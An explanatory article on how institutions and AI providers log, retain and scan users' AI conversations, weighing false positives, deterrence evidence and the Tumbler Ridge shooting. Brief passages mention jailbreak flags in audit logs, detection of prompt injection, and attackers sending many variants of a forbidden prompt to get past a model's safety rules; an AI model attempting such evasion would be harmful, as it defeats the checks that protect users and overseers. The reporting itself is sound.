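# Monitoring Users of Institutional AI Tools: Privacy, Chilling Effects and Misuse Prevention

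## What institutions record and who can read it

Schools, universities, hospitals and employers now give people AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude for study and work. Access is usually through a managed account, which the institution issues and administers. The company that supplies the tool is the provider. The institution can often store what people type into a managed account, search it later, and scan it with software for misuse. Misuse here means use that breaks the law or the institution's rules, or that signals serious danger to someone, though institutions differ on what counts.

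Administrators hope that monitoring will catch misuse and deter it through the risk of being caught. Monitoring may also have a chilling effect, in which people avoid legitimate conduct because they fear that others will watch, judge or punish them. How much weight each effect deserves depends partly on what records the institution holds and who can read them.

The two kinds of record that matter are prompt logs and metadata. A prompt log stores the text of what a user typed and what the tool answered. Metadata covers use rather than content, such as who signed in, when and how often.

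### One prompt, from keyboard to deletion

Suppose a payroll officer at a university uses Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat on her managed account to write a letter asking her manager for shorter hours during medical treatment. She gives Copilot her name, job and diagnosis so that the letter will be complete.

Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes how the service handles her prompt. The prompt goes first to the orchestrator, software that passes text between parts of the service and runs safety checks. If the university allows web search, the orchestrator may also send Bing a query of a few words, without her name or her employer's. A language model then writes the letter. Before the letter reaches her screen, Microsoft stores the prompt and the reply in Exchange, the university's email system, where the university can audit or retrieve them for a legal case.

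The stored copy sits in a hidden folder of her own mailbox. Microsoft explains in its retention guidance that it did not design the folder for users or administrators to open directly, but that compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which find and export evidence.

Microsoft also writes an entry in an audit log. According to Microsoft, the entry records the user, the time, the application, the names and addresses of any files that Copilot opened, and a marker for a suspected jailbreak, which is an attempt to bypass the model's safety rules. It contains only identification numbers for the conversation itself, not the text. Even so, this metadata can reveal sensitive information through file names, such as "grievance against head of department".

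All of this happens to every prompt, even when no one is suspected of anything. Whether a person reads the letter depends on what the university has switched on. A classifier is software that sorts conversations into categories such as "self-harm" or "data leak", and a flag marks a conversation for review. If the university runs a policy to detect health information, the officer's prompt may match it and be sent to a reviewer's queue. That flag would be a false positive, meaning one on a conversation with no misuse or danger. Classifiers do produce such errors. According to an earlier version of Microsoft's instructions for administrators, the reviewer sees the full text of the message.

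Deleting a chat does not immediately remove it from the university's records. If the university keeps prompts for 30 days and the officer deletes her chat after ten, it disappears from her screen but moves to another hidden folder in her mailbox. eDiscovery searches can still find it there until the 30 days have passed and a clean-up job has removed it, typically within another week or so. Even a rule to delete everything after one day can leave a message searchable for 16 days, according to Microsoft. A legal hold, which is an instruction to preserve material for a lawsuit or an investigation, suspends deletion for as long as it lasts. If the officer leaves her job, any messages still under a retention rule stay in an inactive mailbox, which compliance staff can also search.

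### Three watchers

The university may monitor use of the AI tool, the provider runs its own checks, and security software on the laptop or network may do so too. That software often comes from a company unconnected to the AI tool.

Providers check for breaches of their own usage policies and set their own retention periods. When a user at a client organisation deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, according to the company's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. If Anthropic's classifiers have flagged the chat as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. An institution that promises its staff deletion after a month can therefore guarantee this only for its own copy.

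Some institutions build their own tools on a provider's model and negotiate "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps nothing after answering. Since 9 June 2026, however, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days even for these customers. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. It also says its staff cannot read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

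In August 2026, OpenAI previewed another approach, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations, while the content stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, except that OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review.

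OpenAI reserves a broad right to run classifiers on any ordinary business data customers submit, including to understand how people use its services, according to *Automated Content Classification of Business Data*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. OpenAI describes the resulting labels as metadata that contain none of the underlying data. Nobody can reconstruct a conversation from a label, but a label such as "self-harm" on a named person's chat would reveal the most sensitive thing in it, so the word "metadata" in a privacy notice is less reassuring than it sounds.

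Software on a device or network can also monitor AI use outside managed accounts. According to Microsoft's overview, Microsoft Purview, a suite of compliance and security tools, can detect the use of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and other services through browser activity. On Windows computers that an institution has enrolled, Purview can warn people who try to paste a credit card number into ChatGPT, or block the paste. If the institution has also set up a policy to capture content, it can keep prompts and replies from these outside tools under the same kind of retention rules as Copilot's. Institutions have a reason to monitor these tools because confidential data can leak through shadow AI, the use of AI tools for work or study outside the accounts the institution provides.

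OpenAI tells people who want to keep their activity outside organisational administration to sign in with a personal account. That keeps a chat out of the employer's workspace, but on an enrolled work laptop the employer may still be able to capture it from the browser.

### What administrators can obtain

OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* repeats a notice that users receive at set-up. According to the notice, administrators may be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete what users submit and what ChatGPT answers, along with uploaded files, conversation history and metadata such as sign-ins and device details. The notice covers business, education and healthcare accounts, and what administrators can do depends on each organisation's settings and the law. If an organisation later claims its email domain, an account that someone had been managing alone can come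 under the same controls.

An administrator's role alone does not give access to chats in bulk, however. On the Enterprise plan, OpenAI reserves the credentials that unlock sensitive compliance data for workspace owners, who rank above administrators. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a platform, open to Enterprise and Edu customers, that sends logs to an institution's legal and security software. Only an owner can grant permission to pull conversation messages, but ordinary administrators can grant access to narrower logs, such as sign-in records. The platform keeps its logs for 30 days, and an institution that wants them for longer must copy them continuously to its own systems, where its own retention rules apply. The logs include chats that a user has locked with a PIN. More than a dozen outside security products can connect to the platform, but only Relativity currently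 accepts the newest form of conversation log.

OpenAI has not always described these powers so openly. Until late May 2026, its enterprise privacy terms stated that "only end users can view their conversations" within an organisation. On 28 May, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded new wording that allows workspace administrators to view, access, export and delete conversations, a change it treats as an expansion of authority. But administrators of Enterprise workspaces, at least, already had access to conversations. An earlier Mozilla Foundation explainer quotes OpenAI telling customers that administrators could get an audit log of conversations through the compliance channel. Users who relied on the old terms may have been mistaken for some time about who could read their conversations.

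Anthropic divides access along similar lines. The Primary Owner of an organisation's account can request exports that may contain conversations, files and usage patterns, according to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*. A continuous feed requires the Compliance API, which only the Primary Owner can turn on, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Other owners can create keys for their own part of the organisation, but administrators cannot see the settings page. The ordinary audit log goes back 180 days and covers events, IP addresses and devices. Anthropic leaves out the titles and text of chats, though there appears to be an exception, because the entry for renaming a conversation has a field for the new name.

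With the compliance interface on, an institution can retrieve more than chats. It can also retrieve transcripts from Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude in Chrome, which works inside the browser, whenever people use them on their own machines with an Enterprise sign-in. Anthropic's *Compliance API* documentation also mentions "inference hooks", which let the institution's own security server check each prompt covered by the policy, and refuse it if necessary, before the model receives it.

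Administrators can use Vault, Google's system for preserving and searching an organisation's data, to search Gemini prompts and responses by user and date, across groups or whole organisational units of up to 5,000, and to export the conversations (Google, 2025). Each search takes place inside a "matter", a workspace for a particular case. According to Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app*, the searcher's account permissions, not the matter, determine which data they can reach. In June 2026 Google added retention rules and legal holds, which override the user's own choices (Google, 2026). If a user deletes a chat during a hold, it disappears from the user's view, but Vault administrators can still see it. The new controls apply to the Gemini app, and Google does not retain requests to the writing assistant inside Gmail or Docs in the same way.

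Microsoft goes furthest in packaging misuse detection as a product. Purview's legal search finds Copilot prompts in the user's mailbox, and its insider-risk tool comes with a ready-made "Risky AI usage" policy that checks for access to protected material and for prompt injection, text written to hijack a model's instructions. A companion tool, Communication Compliance, checks for harassment, threats, adult content and the sharing of sensitive information. Microsoft lists all of these for Copilot and extends most of them to ChatGPT Enterprise if the customer sets up a policy to collect the content.

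Both tools pseudonymise users by default, replacing each name with a code that an authorised person can reverse. According to Microsoft, Communication Compliance also requires an administrator to opt each investigator in, and audit logs record activity. These measures help stop reviewers from browsing colleagues' chats out of curiosity, but they protect users much less once a reviewer has the text. On 8 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that insider-risk analysts would be able to read prompts and responses linked to a risk indicator while the user's name stayed hidden, and that the feature would be on by default. The payroll officer's prompt contains her name, job and diagnosis, so an analyst who read it would know who she was despite the code.

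Purview also lets an institution review interactions that have not been flagged. In earlier instructions for Communication Compliance, Microsoft suggested that organisations new to Copilot might review all interactions, with no conditions set, to learn how people were using it. Its caution was about the storage space this could take up.

### What universities do with these powers

Most institutions probably read very little of what users write, even where they have the power to read conversations. The University of Colorado Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu* page gives unusual detail about what the university collects. It lists every field of user-level metadata, including name, email address, department, first and last day of activity, number of messages, and numbers of tools and projects. One field ranks each user by message volume against everyone else in the university's workspace. The data cover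 a rolling 90 days, and the university says it uses them to understand adoption and fix faults.

According to the same page, the university's IT staff "cannot view individual conversations". But CU Boulder's FAQ makes an exception for legal and compliance purposes, for which campus security staff may request specific data from OpenAI. The Colorado Springs campus does not monitor individuals day to day, but UCCS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* reserves a broader right to audit a person's interactions in "isolated and limited cases", and lists investigations of possible policy violations among the reasons for access. "Cannot" seems to mean that nobody has routine access. An employee deciding whether to ask ChatGPT about a dispute with a supervisor would want to know that the university can still obtain conversations in some cases.

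Duke University bases its assurance of privacy on rules about who may read AI conversations. Belgaumi's *ChatGPT Edu*, an article for the university's IT office, reports that faculty members have no access to students' conversations and that anyone who looks at student data without high-level approval could lose their job. Duke does monitor its systems for phishing, data theft and other attacks. Its security chief also describes it as policy that individuals at Duke do not access the content of AI interactions. Duke tells users that the AI tools come under the same acceptable use policy as Outlook, and the *Duke Acceptable Use Policy* warns that the law may require the university to access and disclose information from its systems.

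A rule enforced by the threat of dismissal can be a strong protection, but it is not a technical barrier, and users do confuse the two. One student, writing on a Duke University site, reasoned that nobody from Duke would be looking at the conversations because OpenAI stores them and the university does not. That conclusion may well be right because of Duke's policy, but the reasoning is wrong, since administrators have access under OpenAI's notice wherever the servers are.

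California State University's campuses offer the strongest privacy assurance. Sonoma State University's *Will faculty be able to see or request to see any conversations* says that nobody on the campus or in the state university system will be able to view users' conversations. Cal Poly, another campus in the system, says that it and the chancellor's office receive only aggregate counts of users, messages and tools, which is less than Colorado collects. But OpenAI offers its compliance channel to Edu customers generally, so unless the system's contract removes that function, Sonoma's assurance holds only while no workspace owner turns it on.

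These are all the universities' own descriptions of their conduct. A published count of how often staff opened users' conversations, and under which exceptions, would be better evidence.

### What metadata revealed at Oxford

Metadata can reveal a lot, although universities present the restriction to metadata as reassuring. *ChatGPT Edu feature reveals researchers' project metadata across universities* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an incident discovered at the University of Oxford by Luc Rocher, an associate professor there. It involved Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which people can connect to their repositories (project folders stored on GitHub). At several universities, thousands of colleagues could see the names of repositories that others had connected to ChatGPT Edu, including private ones, and some details of activity. The cause was a misunderstanding about what the feature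 shared.

Rocher could see a list of projects, how many times a user had interacted with ChatGPT on each, and when those conversations began, but no private code leaked to people without permission to see it. From these records he worked out that a particular Oxford student was using OpenAI's tools on an article for submission, which the student confirmed when he asked.

Rocher reported the problem to Oxford and to OpenAI, and went to the press when he felt neither had responded adequately. Another Oxford researcher, speaking anonymously, called the university's lack of response naïve but acknowledged that the exposure was internal and, though broad, limited in depth. That description of the exposure seems fair. One correct inference about one student also does not show how often such guesses would succeed.

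Still, the data involved were ordinary: a project name, a count and a date. Colorado's published list includes message volume by individual project, which the university classifies as operational information, separate from its data on users. Whether such a record identifies a person depends largely on the name that person gave the project.

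## How software flags misuse, how often it errs and what monitoring prevents

The project names at Oxford came to light when nobody there was looking for misuse. Institutions that do look for it mostly watch for leaks of confidential data, snooping in other people's records, harassment, cheating, threats of violence and signs of self-harm.

### Six kinds of trouble

An employee who pastes a customer list into ChatGPT is usually careless rather than malicious, and the customers are the ones harmed. A nurse who opens a neighbour's medical record harms one patient, and the hospital can often detect this from metadata alone, by checking whether the nurse is on the patient's care team. Harassment hurts a colleague or a classmate, but a message that looks like abuse to a stranger may be an old joke between friends. Cheating is common and mostly damages the cheat's own education, although it is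 also unfair to honest classmates. Threats of violence are rare but can put a whole school in danger. In self-harm cases, the person at risk is usually the user, who may be looking for help and may stop looking if the wrong adult confronts them with what they typed.

Software finds some of these more easily than others. A credit card number has a fixed format, so a simple pattern search will catch most of them. Despair and malice are harder to detect and need a classifier, which typically gives each conversation a score. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which the software flags a conversation. Lowering it catches more real cases but also flags more harmless conversations.

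No single threshold suits all six. A school might accept a hundred mistaken flags to find one suicidal pupil if a mistake leads only to a quiet word with a counsellor, but it could hardly accept a hundred false accusations of cheating to catch one cheat. A threshold that is tolerable when a counsellor responds to flags may be too low if the police respond instead.

In some systems, people review a flag before deciding how to respond. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching (which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known prohibited material) identify suspicious activity. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context and consider any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, because automated systems can detect a signal but miss intent or nuance. The staff may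 dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

The chain in American schools is longer. According to Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, software typically passes a suspicious excerpt to a moderator at the monitoring company, who decides whether the software has made a mistake. If it hasn't, the excerpt goes to a school official, who might show it to a police officer.

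### What the school vendors count

Securly sells web filtering and monitoring to schools. Its *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covers 1,196,304 conversations that 116,950 students had on school devices in 1,312 districts between 1 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. About one in five (241,519) fell outside the district's policy on AI use, and the software blocked the request or steered the student back to a permitted topic.

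In 94.6 per cent of the conversations in this fifth, the student was trying to get the AI to complete schoolwork. Securly's example is a pupil who pasted in a multiple-choice question about the principles of Puritanism. Games made up another 2.2 per cent. Sexual content, firearms and hunting, gambling, drugs and hate came to less than one per cent each, and self-harm is not in the breakdown. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, made this fifth sound more alarming than it was by describing it as involving cheating, self-harm, bullying and other problematic behaviour.

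Securly counts safety concerns separately. Its wellness scanner flagged 24,174 prompts for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. Dividing the 1.2 million conversations by that number gives the figure of one red flag in every 50 interactions, which is rough because each conversation may contain many prompts. The flags also seem to come only from districts that had switched the scanner on, in which case the rate in those districts would be higher.

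Securly counted flags rather than confirmed dangers. Some flags were plainly right. Klein reports that one student asked an AI tool for help with an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Another searched the web for the nerves of the forearm and wrist, then asked an AI tool how to commit suicide. Securly revealed both students' identities to their districts. But neither Securly nor Klein reports how many of the other flags proved correct on investigation.

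There is some reason to suspect that many did not. Securly flagged 2 per cent of AI interactions but only 0.4 per cent of web searches. Students may tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine. Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, told Klein that it was too early to explain the gap, and that the company had spent many years refining its system for searches, while its work on AI conversations was new. The gap could also arise if the newer system wrongly flags more interactions.

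The flags are also spread very unevenly across the tools. ChatGPT accounted for 42 per cent of the conversations and 81 per cent of the flags, or about one flag for every 26 conversations. Securly's own school chatbot produced one for every 760 or so. Students may discuss their troubles with ChatGPT and use the school's chatbot for homework, or the districts that use each tool may differ. Lightspeed Systems, a rival monitoring company, attributed 45.9 per cent of problematic interactions to Character.ai, a service for talking to invented characters, and 37 per cent to ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo. Character.ai does not appear in Securly's list. Both companies look for roughly the same dangers on American school devices, but their results differ considerably, probably because their customers allow different services and their classifiers count different things.

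Bloomberg's *Monitoring Students' AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) reports that before the 2025 school year, some of these companies warned educators that unmonitored chatbots could lead to deaths. One pitch read, "Student lives depend on it." The companies' interest in selling their software does not make their figures false, but it gives them little reason to publish how many of their alerts are false alarms.

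O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, studied what companies that monitor students online tell their customers. They found 14 companies by searching a database of government spending and an index of education technology, and had two people independently code each company's website until they agreed on every label. Ten companies reported using AI to flag activity. Only six reported a second check by a human team, so the other eight may lack the moderator in Gizmodo's chain. Twelve monitor students around the clock, including outside school, and two offer a crisis response in which company staff may contact the police at their discretion.

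Companies that use human reviewers would probably say so on their websites, since human review is a selling point, but some might not. O'Daffer and Bloss also note how little research exists on whether such monitoring works.

### Why most flags for rare dangers are wrong

Even a good classifier will produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a university's students and staff have 100,000 conversations with an AI tool, 100 of them dangerous. If the classifier catches 90 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it will flag 90 dangerous conversations and 1,998 others.

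The classifier flags 90 of the 100 dangerous conversations and 2 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. Staff therefore receive 2,088 flags, of which 90, or about 4 per cent, are right. Most flags are wrong despite the classifier's low error rate because that rate applies to so many harmless conversations.

The general formula is short. Let *b* be the base rate (the share of all conversations that are really dangerous), *s* the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

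*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also tiny. The table shows results for 100,000 conversations, first at different base rates and then at different thresholds.

| Case | Real cases | Caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Rarer danger | 10 | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
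| Commoner danger | 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Something as common as cheating | 20,000 | 18,000 | 1,600 | 92% |
| Higher threshold (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 100 | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| Lower threshold (catches 98%, wrongly flags 8%) | 100 | 98 | 7,992 | 1% |

Only the base rate changes in the first four rows. If pupils cheated about as often as Securly's figures suggest, a classifier's flags for cheating would be right nine times in ten. With the same error rates, its flags for a danger that occurs ten times in 100,000 would almost always be wrong. A supplier that advertises one accuracy figure for all its categories leaves out the most important number, the rate at which each kind of trouble occurs among the customer's own users.

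The last two rows show the effect of moving the threshold. Raising it cuts false flags by 90% but misses 40 dangerous conversations instead of ten. Lowering it catches eight more dangerous conversations but adds about 6,000 false flags. The right choice depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false flag, and that comparison depends on values and on what happens after a flag.

The table also gives reason to doubt that the number of flags shows how much danger there is. Even if none of the 100,000 conversations were dangerous, the classifier in the original example would still flag 2,000 of them, or one in 50, the same as Securly's rate. Securly has not published its error rates, so nobody outside the company can say whether its flags were mostly right or mostly wrong. A rate of one in 50 could occur if thousands of students were in danger, or if hardly any were and the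 classifier erred 2 per cent of the time.

Although only about four per cent of the flagged conversations in the original example are dangerous, a flagged conversation is still 43 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. That is a good reason for a trained person to read it carefully, but not to call the police. Suppose that reviewers recognise nine tenths of the real cases and correctly dismiss 95 per cent of the false ones. They then pass on 81 real cases and about 100 false ones, so nearly half of their referrals are right. But they also miss nine real cases that the software had caught, and they have to read 1,998 harmless conversations, which could easily include the payroll officer's letter about her medical treatment.

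### What happened when schools checked

Companies don't publish their false-alarm rates, so the public can usually learn them only where a school district has kept its own count. An Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), obtained such a count from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district used Gaggle, software that scans what students write and store on school accounts. In ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

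About a third of the alerts in Lawrence deserved some attention, much better than the 4 per cent in the worked example. Part of the difference may come from moderators who weed out mistakes before the school hears of them. Another part is probably that officials had only to decide whether an alert was an issue, and many issues at a school don't put anybody in danger. The tally also leaves out the students whom Gaggle missed.

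Gaggle's mistakes included flagging one student, Natasha Torkzaban, for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". She and other student journalists and artists have since sued the district. The software also flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' online storage before the principal's office called the students in. Students who had kept copies on their own devices used them to show that the software was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022) had noted three years earlier that software may be unable to distinguish a student reading about the poet Sylvia Plath, who died by suicide, from a student considering suicide.

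Officials in Lawrence also credit the technology with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those judgements were correct, many parents would think 800 false alarms acceptable. Whether they are acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and elsewhere the harm has been much worse than an embarrassing visit to the principal.

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through a function tied to her school email. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The monitoring software Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that her parents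 could not speak to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

The software flagged a written statement about killing people, which is what schools pay it to find, so this was not simply a classifier error, although her mother blames software that picks up words without looking at context. The worse failure was in the response to the flag. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little room for an adult to read the rest of the chat and conclude that it was a stupid joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished it had treated the episode as a "teachable moment". Patterson has an obvious interest in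 saying so, but he is right that the school and the state, not Gaggle, decide whether a flag leads to a conversation or jail.

Lurye reports another arrest over a joke, but it is weaker evidence about schools because Snapchat's own software caught the joke and Snapchat alerted the FBI. A girl in Florida had joked about school shootings on a private Snapchat story, and police arrested her on school grounds within hours. At a school in West Palm Beach, by contrast, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer, and Lightspeed's software caught it even though they deleted it. A student journalist there said the two "were taken away like five minutes later". Lurye does not say whether they meant the threat.

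Flags for self-harm can also bring in the police. The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows compulsory mental health examinations. The children may have got help in time, but an involuntary examination shows only that somebody feared for the child, not that the fear was correct. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging. Judging whether the hospitalisations helped would require knowing what the examinations found and how the children were doing a year later.

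### The evidence that monitoring works

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from research on snooping in hospitals. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied a large academic medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees between January and July 2018 for opening the records of patients they were not treating. On the night of the breach, 219 randomly chosen employees received an email telling them that the centre had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so that punishment would not affect the comparison.

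Four of the 219 people who received the email committed another breach (2 per cent), compared with 90 of the 225 who did not receive it (40 per cent). Those 90 people committed 326 further breaches, of which 313 involved the same patient as the first time, which suggests that most were following somebody they knew.

The paper calls the study "nonrandomized" without explaining why, even though the researchers selected the recipients randomly. Its description of the statistics refers to hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, which are unrelated to the experiment and appear to be left over from another paper. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting this kind of snooping. These problems are unlikely to account for a difference between 2 and 40 per cent, but it would be useful for researchers with no commercial interest to repeat the study at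 other hospitals.

The centre monitored both groups in the trial. Its software flagged the first breach by all 444 people, and 40 per cent of those who heard nothing carried on. Silent monitoring evidently did not stop them, though a polite email stopped others. The trial is therefore good evidence for telling people promptly that somebody has noticed, but it is no evidence that storing everyone's records deters anyone.

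Snooping is also unusually easy to detect. The rule was clear, and the centre later verified that every flagged access was a breach, so false positives were hardly a problem. The flags depended on who had opened which record, and nobody had to interpret what an employee had written. A warning email about a suspected cry for help would depend on that kind of interpretation, so false positives would be a greater concern.

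Research on attitudes gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, analysed questionnaires from 303 staff at a large Taiwanese hospital. Staff who thought that punishment for breaching the hospital's privacy policy would be severe or certain were more likely to say that they intended to comply, and the effect of certainty depended on how closely they believed the hospital monitored them. Kuo and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping monitoring to the minimum that regulations require. The survey went to units that were willing to take part, and it recorded intentions, which do not always match behaviour, especially when the questions concern rules at work.

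Other research suggests that monitoring can cause the behaviour it is meant to stop. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored were substantially more likely to report breaking rules, for example by stealing equipment or working slowly on purpose. Because this may only show that employers monitor workplaces where people already misbehave, the second study was an experiment. About 200 other employees were given tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than the rest.

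Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a loss of agency. People who feel watched see their conduct as the watcher's responsibility, so they feel less guilty when they break a rule. *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023), the academic version, links the effect to how fairly people think their organisation treats them. A summary by Advisory Board (2022), a healthcare consultancy, reports the accompanying advice, which is to treat employees fairly and tell them openly what data the organisation collects and how it will use them.

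These findings fit the hospital trial better than they first appear to. The hospital employees received a message about something specific they had done, which reminded them that they were responsible for it, whereas participants in the experiment knew only that somebody was watching. It would be rash to apply either result directly to AI tools, since cheating on a short task for a researcher is very different from pasting patient data into a chatbot. Together, though, they suggest that an institution gains more from telling people about breaches they have committed than from reminding everyone that it can see them.

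The evidence is thinnest for suicide and violence, where the stakes are highest. RAND, an American research organisation, examined AI monitoring for suicide risk in a report by Ayer, Boudreaux, Welburn Paige and colleagues, later published in its own journal as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). According to K-12 Dive, a news site for school leaders, the report concluded that the tools could be one useful way for schools to help prevent suicide. The parents, advocates and school staff RAND interviewed worried about the security of sensitive data, the lack of oversight and the lack of research into accuracy. RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024), an interview with Welburn Paige, cites the report's warning that such programmes could harm vulnerable students.

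An Associated Press investigation carried by The Independent reports that RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and that no independent study has shown the software to measurably lower student suicide rates or reduce violence. This lack of evidence does not show that the software fails, because suicide is so rare that a single district could run it for years without being able to tell whether it had saved anyone. Nobody seems to have done the large comparison between districts that might settle the question. Boudreaux argues in the same investigation that a school without enough counsellors will not prevent more suicides by generating more alerts.

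### Tumbler Ridge

The strongest argument for monitoring comes from a consumer account rather than one managed by an institution. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teaching assistant at a nearby school before taking her own life. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

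OpenAI's systems had flagged her account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities", the Associated Press reported in *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They decided against it because they saw no sign of credible or imminent planning, and OpenAI banned the account instead.

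Each stage of monitoring worked as designed. A classifier picked out the account from hundreds of millions, and people read the conversations and decided they did not meet the company's threshold for calling the police. OpenAI now thinks that threshold was too strict. Two weeks after the shooting, its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had loosened its criteria over the preceding months and no longer required a user to have discussed a target, a means and a time (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria.

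The ban was less effective than it seemed. After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. A company loses sight of a user it bans, and anyone determined enough can return with another email address or switch to another service.

A referral might have saved eight lives. The attacker had a history of mental health contacts with the police, so officers who received OpenAI's report could have combined it with what they already knew. Before the shooting, nobody had both the conversations and that history. A school that flagged similar conversations on a managed account would be better placed than OpenAI in one respect, because its staff would know the student. But police who already knew of her difficulties had not been able to prevent the attack, and a report in June would have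 helped only if it led to a measure that was still protecting people in February.

OpenAI has not published how many other accounts it flagged for violence that year, or how many of their owners went on to hurt no one, so this case can't show how often its flags were right. The dozen employees had to judge the account without knowing what its owner would do. If they had alerted police about every account that looked like it, most of the people police visited might well have been harmless. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted a similarly broad review, in which the company would look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether police should see it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

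Altman apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". He had earlier asked for a national standard on when AI companies must report a flagged user. In September the province sued OpenAI in California. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

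OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), and says these are helping to disrupt violent plots. One of the two news stories it cited as support concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies, which would make the conversation harder to judge.

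OpenAI has not said how the third-quarter total compares with earlier ones, how many of the referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations it flagged to arrive at 200 referrals. It has promised a safety report with "relevant data" every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing a breakdown of referrals by country or a count of banned accounts.

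## What a chilling effect is and how it differs from deterrence

Monitoring can lead people not to type a prompt they otherwise would have. This is deterrence if the prompt would have been misuse, and a chilling effect if it would have been legitimate. Unwritten prompts leave no record, so counts of flags and police referrals don't measure either effect.

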